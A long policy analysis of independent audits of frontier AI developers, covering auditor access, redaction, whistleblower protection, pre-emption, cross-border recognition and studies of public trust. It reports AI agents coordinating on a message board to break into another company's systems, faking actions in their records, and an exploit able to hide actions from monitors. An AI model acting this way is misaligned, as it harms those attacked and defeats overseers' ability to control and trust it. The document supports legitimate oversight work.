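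The first two tasks used simple models with five input features, and the probes were trained on examples with known answers, which real auditors rarely have. The study did not test access to documents, logs or staff. Even so, it supports guaranteeing a large number of queries in a law on hiring tools, and access to model internals in a law on frontier developers. A developer that refuses to open its model could offer more queries instead, but extra queries would be a poor substitute if the auditor's job is to detect deception.

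### What the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act guarantee

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the auditor may see** | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, unredacted and on request |
| **Limits the developer may set** | Bans on taking notes, copying, keeping or removing material; review on site; confidentiality | The same | Reasonable limits, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
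| **Must the report state what the auditor could not see?** | No | No | Yes |
| **What officials receive** | The redacted report | The redacted report, and probably an unredacted copy | The full report, with supporting material on request |
| **Procedure for challenging a redaction** | None | None | Review by the Commerce Department within 30 days |

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to materials but did not mention staff or systems. An auditor who wanted to interview an engineer or run a model would have to argue that the law implies a right to do so.

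The restrictions on notes could do more damage. Suppose an auditor spends two weeks reading test logs in a locked room at Corvane, the fictional developer, and is not allowed to write anything down. If she finds a result on the ninth day that contradicts one she read on the second, she may not be able to find the earlier page again. Anyone who rechecks her work will have no notes to consult. California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, so Corvane's ban on notes could conflict with state law.

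Illinois lets developers redact their own audit reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, but only as far as the need for secrecy allows. State officials who request a report get the redacted version. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to hold some, but the audit provisions do not entitle them to any. The attorney general could sue over an excessive redaction but would first have to suspect what it hid.

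Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO would send its assessment to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it before officials saw it. The department, the U.S. attorney general and participating state attorneys general could ask for a review of a redaction they thought too broad. Researchers and journalists could not ask for a review, although they may be the first to notice that something is missing.

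The bill also lets developers make any redaction reasonably necessary to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". An assessment of safeguards is mostly about such mechanisms, so a developer could try to justify redacting nearly all of the evidence. A drafter should limit this ground to details that would help someone defeat a safeguard, and bar developers from redacting the auditor's conclusions or the list of what the auditor could not examine.

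### What three outsiders could establish about OpenAI's agents

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, no law gave outsiders a right to investigate. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not even trigger California's reporting duty. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist investigated by agreement with OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agreement limited them to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they cooperated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test they were taking contributed.

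For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that selects mostly attackers. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had used the message board where the attack was planned, and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The investigators concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them (58%) had joined the attack.

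They also tested whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any auditor can use this method to detect a selective handover, unless the developer has altered both sets of records consistently.

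Other matters stayed out of reach:

- **The main model.** About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.
- **The wider pattern.** Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Both were outside the agreed scope, as was the question of how training had produced the behaviour.
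- **The repairs.** The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.
- **The honesty of the records.** At least 96 transcripts contained actions that agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. Agents running on the same model had made up about 5% of the attackers. The analysis ran to more than a thousand pages, and the investigators had to accept much of it without checking. It contained errors they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

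The report is still good evidence of how the agents cooperated, because the investigators could compare the board with the agents' own reasoning, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. OpenAI described the work as an "independent investigation of model alignment issues involved in this incident", which readers could easily take to cover the causes and the fix. Press accounts can also get the scope wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the review period as 7 to 13 July, whereas the report gives 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all its data came from the last week.

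### What evaluators have agreed to

Contracts on publication changed quickly during 2026. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and noted that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of its system for monitoring agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

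In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after a similar pledge by Anthropic. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff have employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

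OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with terms for METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it offers access to the model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems that each assessment requires. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

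| Engagement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Two versions of the model, its raw reasoning, and answers to questions | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR and Redwood pilot, July and August | Code, documents and some staff, on OpenAI's devices | Summary only; evaluators could not disclose redactions |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face, August | Transcripts, the message board and nine researchers, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact anything non-public; investigators said whether an important redaction went unexplained |
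| METR at Anthropic, October | Employee-like access for six people | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Selected models, data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article takes these limits from the companies' own announcements. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit credible assessors but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

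Limited access matters more for some of Apollo's questions than for others. One of the four claims it will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. A single hidden attempt would make that claim false, so only a nearly complete record can support it. In the first stage, Apollo will see the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, but the attempts that matter most are the ones the monitors missed.

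### Employees as a source

An auditor who doesn't know a record exists can't ask for it, but an employee may mention it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Von Arx also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

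Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says her team switched off a monitor for two weeks, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no log of it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers should treat a conclusion with such a note as much weaker.

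Employees may keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs. When OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026, it accused them of a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the messages.

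Illinois's whistleblower rules do little for an employee who wants to talk to an auditor. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill protects a developer's employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It covers reports of a substantial danger or a violation of the Act to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not to the outside auditor. It also does not mention the auditor's own staff, who might discover that their firm had removed a finding to please a client.

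The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. An IVO could refer violations to the U.S. attorney general, but the bill does not protect an assessor who reports a violation against their employer's wishes. A drafter should add auditors to the people to whom employees can report with legal protection, extend that protection to auditors' staff and contractors, and prohibit developers from punishing employees who answer an auditor's questions truthfully.

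### The case for secrecy and the answers to it

Some secrets deserve protection. In their pilot review, METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, and publishing the method before the flaw was fixed would have helped other agents or attackers. Developers also fear that evaluators' staff will take technical knowledge to rivals. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary access to a model can let outsiders extract its training data or build an imitation.

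Secrecy can also make a developer more willing to let auditors see its files. The pilot evaluators accepted a public summary with little detail and got deep access to OpenAI's code. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities they found that affected its production safeguards. This may make the public safer, but the summary gives readers little more reason to believe OpenAI than they had before.

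Secure rooms protect secrets without keeping them from the auditor. In the pilot, escorted evaluators worked on OpenAI's devices and never took them off the premises. A developer could let auditors take full notes and keep them in a locked store on site that only the auditors and the regulator can open. This would be much better than banning notes, because others could recheck the work. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having AI summarise it. The errors in the Hugging Face analysis are a reason to use AI summaries only when people can check a sample against the originals.

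Regulators can hold unredacted copies of audit reports, which discourages developers from using secrecy claims to hide embarrassing findings. Those copies could leak or be stolen, however. The Illinois Act lets only officials with a specific need read reports about internal use, and the same limit would be sensible for audit reports.

Giving reasons for redactions helps the public directly, especially if the auditor also says whether the missing passage mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR had seen five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, and tries to mark each conclusion that depends on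 non-public evidence. Readers still have to trust METR, but they can tell which conclusions depend on that trust.

### A checklist for reading a published audit report

1. **What exactly did the auditor examine?** Look for the model version and the dates. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July and did not verify the later repairs.
2. **Who set the questions?** Find out what the developer excluded, and do not treat silence on those subjects as approval.
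3. **Who chose the records?** Trust a random or complete set more than a selection by the developer, and look for a test of completeness.
4. **Could the auditor use the model itself?** If the report says that a model is honest, check whether the auditor could look inside it.
5. **Which facts rest on the developer's word?** Phrases such as "the company stated" mark them. Ask whether the main conclusion would survive if one were false.
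6. **Who did the analysis?** If AI did much of it, find out whose model it was and how much people checked.
7. **Could the auditor talk to employees freely?** Approved lists and company escorts make it less likely that the auditor heard about a hidden problem.
8. **Who could change the text?** A right to approve the whole report is worse than a right to redact secrets. Check whether the auditor says that any redaction affected the conclusions.
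9. **Does the developer's announcement match the report?** Compare the two, since an accurate report can still lead to a misleading press release.
10. **What has changed since?** A new model, a looser framework or a serious incident may mean that the conclusion no longer holds.

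## Making one audit count in several jurisdictions

A report that covers everything one state's law requires may cover little of what another's requires, and the same handful of developers are subject to several laws at once. Suppose Corvane, the fictional developer, needs an Illinois compliance audit, a federal assessment under the FRONTIER Act, outside evaluations under the EU's code of practice and a risk assessment for the South Korean government. Each costs $5 million, and 60% of the work, such as reading test logs, is common to all four. Four separate examinations cost $20 million. If the last three examiners can reuse the shared work, the total falls to $11 million, and scarce experts have more time for other developers.

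Reusing an audit also removes second checks, so a fault that the first examiner misses gets past the other three as well. A good recognition rule avoids duplicate work but still lets somebody recheck the audit.

### What Illinois and California will accept

California, New York and Illinois already have similar rules for large AI developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, all three use the 10²⁶-operation threshold and require large developers to publish a framework and report incidents. They differ in details such as the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. An Illinois auditor will therefore examine controls that the other two states also require, though neither requires an audit.

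Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead. The Illinois General Assembly told the state's emergency agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance for this purpose, but only if they:

- set incident-reporting requirements substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter, although the reports need not go to Illinois;
- aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways;
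- make large developers undergo independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting, under requirements substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.

A developer that chooses this route declares it to the agency. The state then treats the developer as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets the federal rule. Breaking the federal rule also breaks the Illinois Act, so the state attorney general can still seek penalties.

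The FRONTIER Act probably would not qualify. Its compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, and an auditor could finish that work without checking whether the developer reported its incidents to the government. Illinois's own audit leaves out incident reporting too, so the agency might overlook the gap. Section 17 also covers only federal rules, so Illinois could not accept an audit under a stricter New York law, for example.

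California's SB 813 has a looser instruction. Under the text reproduced by GovBuddy, the state agency must minimise duplication "to the extent practicable", including by allowing the use of reports and audits that satisfy substantially similar requirements. But these provisions concern how an auditor qualifies as an IVO. An auditor might use its Illinois work to support an application in California, but Corvane could not submit its Illinois report in place of a Californian one, because California doesn't require one.

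### How far the FRONTIER Act would displace state rules

Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, avoids the need for recognition by leaving only one rule. Section 9 of the bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in these areas:

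- **Transparency:** disclosing how a developer handles catastrophic risks, what its tests for them found, and related facts about its models.
- **Auditing:** any outside examination of a developer's work on catastrophic risks, including duties to obtain certification or give outsiders access to a model, its weights or its training data.
- **Incident reporting:** telling a state body about safety or security incidents.

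States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. New York City's audits of hiring tools would probably survive, since they bind employers and concern discrimination. California's register probably would too, because its duties fall on auditors. Illinois could refuse to buy AI from a developer that has not had a demanding audit.

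The word "new" is a problem because Illinois could argue that an Act signed in July 2026 is not new. However, Rep. Trahan's office wrote that the clause targets the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. King, who supports the bill, says it takes precedence over new state laws.

The clause also reaches further than the audits that would replace the state ones, because it protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever their size. The electronics company in the earlier example, which needs an Illinois audit but no federal one, would need neither under section 9. A state law that made developers open their models to independent testers of catastrophic risk would probably fail too, because it would require access. A law that only limited developers' right to sue those testers would have a better chance of surviving.

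Trahan's November summary would replace this ceiling with a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. It isn't obvious that even Illinois's law is. Its auditors check more duties than the federal compliance auditors would, but the federal government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which Illinois does not. A court might strike down the Illinois audit if it compared the laws as a whole, but keep most of it if it compared them duty by duty. The new text should require a duty-by-duty comparison and name an official to make it.

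The Illinois duty stands unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president cannot cancel them. The department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state rewrote it before any court had ruled on the suits.

### One national rule or state experiments

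*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents a uniform standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. King adds that some state rules could contradict each other, which would force a company to make separate products or leave a state. In a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, gave an example from online safety, saying that some laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the information they could use to do it (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

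CCIA estimates that the federal government would gain about $600 billion through 2035 from overriding state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects, on its own assumptions, from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws generally, so it is almost no evidence about audits of a few very large companies. Schruers's worry about small businesses doesn't apply to those companies. Only one state requires frontier audits, so there is no patchwork of audit duties to remove yet.

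State lawmakers answer that Congress needs their experiments. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who wrote a frontier AI bill in Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy". He was among 203 lawmakers from 42 states who opposed the June draft's three-year freeze on state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft worse than no law because of its sweeping pre-emption. After the sponsors narrowed the pre-emption, he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" (quoted in King).

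Fiefia's position is closer to the bill's than it first appears. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. Frontier audits would then be a federal matter, because a model that escapes its developer in California can do damage in Ohio.

The better argument for letting Illinois continue is that its experiment has no results yet, and the first audit reports may not appear until 2029. If Congress overrode the law in 2027, it would be choosing a national audit rule that borrows much of the Illinois wording without having seen a single audit done under it. A federal floor with a recognition clause like section 17 would give developers most of the savings of a single rule and let New York try its stricter verifier bills. Companies would still have to duplicate some work, but that is acceptable while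 nobody knows which kind of audit works.

### Britain, Singapore, South Korea and China

Foreign governments have made different choices, and none of these four requires an Illinois-style audit of frontier developers.

Britain is trying to improve the auditors first. In a September 2025 roadmap, the government said it would bring together a group to write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and guidance on the information auditors need. It favoured certifying or registering individual professionals as a first step, and promised an £11 million innovation fund.

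**Singapore** is developing test methods. The government-backed AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testers and published the lessons in May 2025. An ongoing version, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened that July. Participation is voluntary, and the tests cover finished applications, such as a hospital's or a bank's, more than the models they are built on.

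**South Korea's** AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks and submit the results to the science ministry. Outside certification is voluntary, but the Act directs developers of "high-impact" systems to try to obtain it and directs public bodies buying such systems to give certified products priority. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

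**China** requires providers of public generative AI services that can influence opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. A national standard in force since November 2025 lists the risks to test for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Separate rules in force since May 2025 require companies holding the personal data of more than 10 million people to audit their compliance with privacy law at least every two years. Companies may do these audits themselves, but regulators can order an outside audit after finding serious risks, and an outside auditor may not audit the same company more than three times in a row.

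Corvane could therefore pass a Chinese assessment without learning whether its model helps people make weapons, or meet South Korea's requirements without any outsider having seen its files. A buyer in Singapore would find test methods but no official verdict on Corvane.

### When American inspectors could not see Chinese audit files

Financial regulators have dealt with this problem for two decades. An accounting firm in any country that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an inspection body created by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The PCAOB can rely on a foreign regulator's inspections, and does so more when that regulator is independent and rigorous. The EU similarly decides whether another country's supervision of auditors is equivalent to its own, and sometimes limits that decision to a fixed period.

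China long refused to let the PCAOB examine audit files in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing state secrets and national security. More than 200 Chinese companies sold shares in New York with audits that American inspectors could not check. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove a company from American exchanges if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three consecutive years, and later shortened the period to two.

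China agreed to inspections in August 2022. PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In seven of them, they concluded that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The share was about 40% across all the firms the PCAOB inspected that year. Eight audits are a small sample, inspectors tend to choose risky ones, and an unsupported opinion can still be correct. Even so, investors had relied on these firms' opinions for years without being able to find out how weak some of the audit work was.

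A larger comparison suggests that the threat of inspection improves audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, than auditors in countries that kept its inspectors out.

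Illinois is in a similar position with its own auditors because its officials are entitled only to redacted reports. Another state that wanted to rely on an Illinois audit could not ask Illinois to vouch for the work. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department see the audit files but does not provide a way to share them with foreign supervisors. A drafter should make recognition depend on access to the files, as Congress did, and allow supervisors to exchange them in confidence.

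### Which parts of an audit can cross a border

Evidence and methods are the easiest parts of an audit to reuse in another jurisdiction. If an auditor records the exact prompts, model version and scoring rules, an assessor in Seoul can judge the test without accepting American law. The auditor must also document the limits of each record. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record include whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what the auditor left out. They cite measurements of public web pages in which 74 readings had stopped exactly at the instrument's size limit. Anyone could verify that nobody had altered those records and still be misled about the pages.

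One jurisdiction can accept an auditor's qualifications from another if both check the same things. Illinois requires auditors to be competent but appoints nobody to verify it, so it could accept California's IVO designation as proof once California starts granting it. Claims of independence need more care because the same words can describe very different arrangements. British guidance on public-sector AI calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team". That could mean colleagues under the same manager, who score 1 out of 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, or an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, who scores 3. A reader in another jurisdiction therefore needs the score or the facts behind it.

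Legal protection mostly applies only in the jurisdiction that grants it. The immunity in section 5(q) covers liability under federal and state law, so it gives an IVO no clear defence if victims in Germany sue there under German law. Belgium's protection for security researchers does not bind an American court. An auditor or tester who works across borders needs protection in each place, or a contract in which the developer promises not to sue anywhere, though that contract would not stop victims from suing or prosecutors from bringing charges.

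A finding that a model's risk is acceptable does not carry over from one country to another either, because countries share benefits and harms unequally. In the earlier example, Corvane's model with filters passed the American test because its yearly benefits were $15 billion and its expected harm was $5 billion. Suppose another country receives 2% of the benefits, or $300 million a year, and would bear 10% of the harm, or $500 million. Its government could accept every number in the IVO's report, apply the same test to its own people, and reject the model.

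An audit report meant for several jurisdictions should keep its findings separate from its verdict. Corvane's IVO could report what share of dangerous requests the filters blocked on a given version, estimate the remaining risk, and only then give its opinion under the FRONTIER Act. A foreign regulator could use the first two parts, recheck a sample, and reach its own verdict.

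## Measuring whether trust rises

A foreign regulator can recheck an auditor's tests, but most people will learn only that a developer passed. Researchers have begun to measure how people react to such news. Most of their experiments use certification labels, because people who never read an audit report usually see its result as a label on the product.

### Experiments with labels

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults, representative of the country by age and gender. Each person picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation created for digital services that pass an outside audit, and asked people to rate their trust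 again, assuming the AI had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

Participants rated the same system before and after seeing the label, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. The foundation also paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, although it had no part in the design or analysis.

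The label covers security, data protection, reliability of service and fair treatment of users, but doesn't show how often an AI gives the right answer. Median trust rose even for medical diagnosis, where accuracy matters most. Some of the 12 people the researchers interviewed worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 found that the label's "fair user interaction" heading covered what they had expected.

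de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of repeated ratings by randomly choosing who saw a label. Participants read about fictional AI systems, such as one that screens job applicants, and rated on a seven-point scale how competent and reliable they thought each one was.

| Participants | What they saw | Rise in rating with a label |
|---|---|---|
| 128, mostly in Germany | No label or a simple one | About 1.0 |
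| 232, mostly in Germany | No label, a simple one, or one listing seven principles | 2.1 for the simple label, 2.6 for the detailed one |
| 846, mostly in Britain | No label or the detailed one | About 0.8 |

The last experiment deserves the most weight, because it was the largest and its participants roughly matched the British population by gender, age and ethnicity. The same detailed label had about three times as large an effect in the second experiment, whose participants came from social media and direct messages, so none of these figures can be taken as the typical effect of a label. Participants in the British comparison group read that their system "has not received a certification label", so part of the difference between the groups may be a penalty for lacking a label rather than a reward for having one.

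That experiment also found a penalty for a missing label. People who had seen a labelled system rated the next, unlabelled system 3.9 for competence on average, against 4.2 from people who had seen no labels. Participants evidently counted a missing certificate against a product, as they must for Grossman's argument about the silent apple seller to hold. But they saw a notice that the certificate was missing, and companies rarely publish one.

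*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, lists earlier experiments in which labels did not change trust, including one from 2024 on AI certification. It also cites work suggesting that labels raise trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness.

### Whether people notice who audited what

de Almeida and colleagues did not check whether participants had noticed or understood the label. Everyone who saw it in the British experiment read that a specialised foundation had awarded it after a panel of experts verified the system. Nobody saw a label from an auditor whom the developer had chosen and paid, so the results cannot show whether that would have mattered.

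People care who the auditor is when surveys draw attention to it. In Scharowski and colleagues' survey, 49% of answers named the government as the body that should award a label, 37% named a non-governmental organisation, and only 5% named a company. Many interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) liked the idea of a central body issuing AI labels. In a survey experiment that varied the kind of audit, 3,002 respondents rewarded firms for having audits but valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. The difference that mattered in the Gujarat trial, between an outside auditor picked by the audited company and one assigned by a regulator, is subtler.

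Research on elections suggests that people may pay more attention to who conducts an audit than to what it finds. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues showed 2,000 Americans descriptions of post-election audits. How officials conducted the audit, including who did it, affected confidence much more than what the audit found, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. If readers of AI audits behave the same way, a regulator could raise trust by appointing a respected auditor, even if the report had many qualifications.

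People may also respond to a mark they know nothing about. In the survey of 1,560 UK adults behind the British Assessment Bureau's *Britain’s £5 Billion Trust Problem*, almost a third thought they recognised at least one of three trust marks that the Bureau had invented. The Bureau sells certification, so it benefits if people worry about fake marks, but the result is still a warning to anyone designing a real mark.

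All the AI systems in de Almeida and colleagues' experiments were fictional, and none had passed an audit it should have failed. A label in such an experiment would raise trust by the same amount whether the auditor was strict or lax. These studies are good evidence that a label can raise trust, but they don't show whether the added trust is deserved.

### Support for audits and trust in their results

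Polls show high support for independent testing. In 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, commissioned a poll in nine countries on whether independent experts should test powerful AI for safety. Agreement ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a June 2026 poll of 1,690 American adults, 89% backed independent review of the most powerful systems before release. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that Republican voters preferred mandatory to voluntary testing by 71% to 17%, in a poll supplied by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants such rules.

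Trust in the governments that would write and enforce the rules varies much more. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 89% of Indians trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 81% in Singapore. The two American figures come from different surveys, one asking about regulating "effectively" and the other "responsibly", so the gap does not necessarily show a fall in trust.

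Someone who wants audits because they distrust developers may still distrust a developer that passes one. In the Verasight poll, 43% thought industry-drafted rules were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. More than half said they were too unfamiliar with the subject to say whom they would trust to judge whether AI is safe. Those people have no settled view of auditors that a law could change, and a scandal might give them their first impression.

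Many Australians also want AI rules but don't know who applies them. In Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones when given only those two options, but just 9% had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute.

Polls also tend to leave out the drawbacks of verification. Fathom's *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* describes a survey that did ask people to weigh verification against slower innovation, and reports durable support. However, its announcement gives no percentages, and Fathom promotes the IVO model, which would benefit from such support. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a survey of 2,000 American adults, asked separately whether powerful AI needs oversight and which kind of institution people would trust to provide it. Pollsters should ask both questions and add a third, on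 whether a favourable report from that institution would change the respondent's mind.

### What investors did when inspectors arrived

The closest real-world measurement comes from financial audits, where researchers could observe what investors did with their money. American public companies already had to be audited, but until 2003 accounting firms reviewed one another's work, usually every three years. The PCAOB then began inspecting the firms. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) studied whether investors believed the audited figures more afterwards.

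The researchers used share prices to infer how much investors believed reported earnings. Analysts forecast what a company will earn, and the share price moves when the reported figure differs. Investors should react more strongly to a surprise of a given size, good or bad, if they think the reported figure is reliable. The researchers measured the price change over the three days around each announcement and estimated how much it grew with the size of the surprise. Economists call this slope the earnings response coefficient.

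A simple comparison of the years before and after 2003 would have been misleading. Investors were reassessing all company accounts after Enron, and Congress had changed other rules at the same time. But the PCAOB did not start inspecting everyone at once:

- In 2003 it carried out limited inspections of the four largest firms.
- From 2004 it inspected every firm with more than 100 public clients each year.
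- It spread the first inspections of smaller American firms over three years, starting in 2004.

Companies also end their financial years in different months, so some reported their first results after an inspection well before others did.

The researchers could therefore compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with companies whose auditors had not. For large auditors, the comparison group was foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors abroad were not covered by the first inspections. For small auditors, it was American companies whose auditors had not yet been inspected. For example, if the price response to a 1% surprise rises from 3.7% to 4.8% in the inspected group and from 3.5% to 3.9% in the other, 0.4 points of the inspected group's rise reflect whatever affected both groups, and the remaining 0.7 points are the estimated effect of inspection.

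The real estimate for large auditors was also an increase of about 0.7 points, or almost a fifth. A 1% earnings surprise moved the share price by 3.7% before inspections began and by about 4.4% afterward. For clients of small auditors, the response rose by 28%, to about 4.7%. Trading around the release of annual reports also increased.

Gipper and colleagues tested several other explanations for the effect. It was no larger for former clients of Arthur Andersen, who had the most reason to reassure investors on their own initiative. Companies exempt from a new rule on internal controls showed at least as large a change, so the effect did not depend on that rule. The effect was weak after the limited inspections of 2003 and stronger after the full ones, as one would expect if investors were learning what the inspectors did.

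The evidence is weaker for small auditors. When the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, the effect stayed positive but was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because few companies had results from both before and after an inspection. They also accept that other parts of the 2002 reform may have contributed, and that much improved peer review might have worked too.

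Stronger reactions show that investors believed the figures more, but they don't prove that the figures were more accurate. Lamoreaux found that auditors who could be inspected warned more often about failing clients, which suggests that at least some of the extra belief was deserved.

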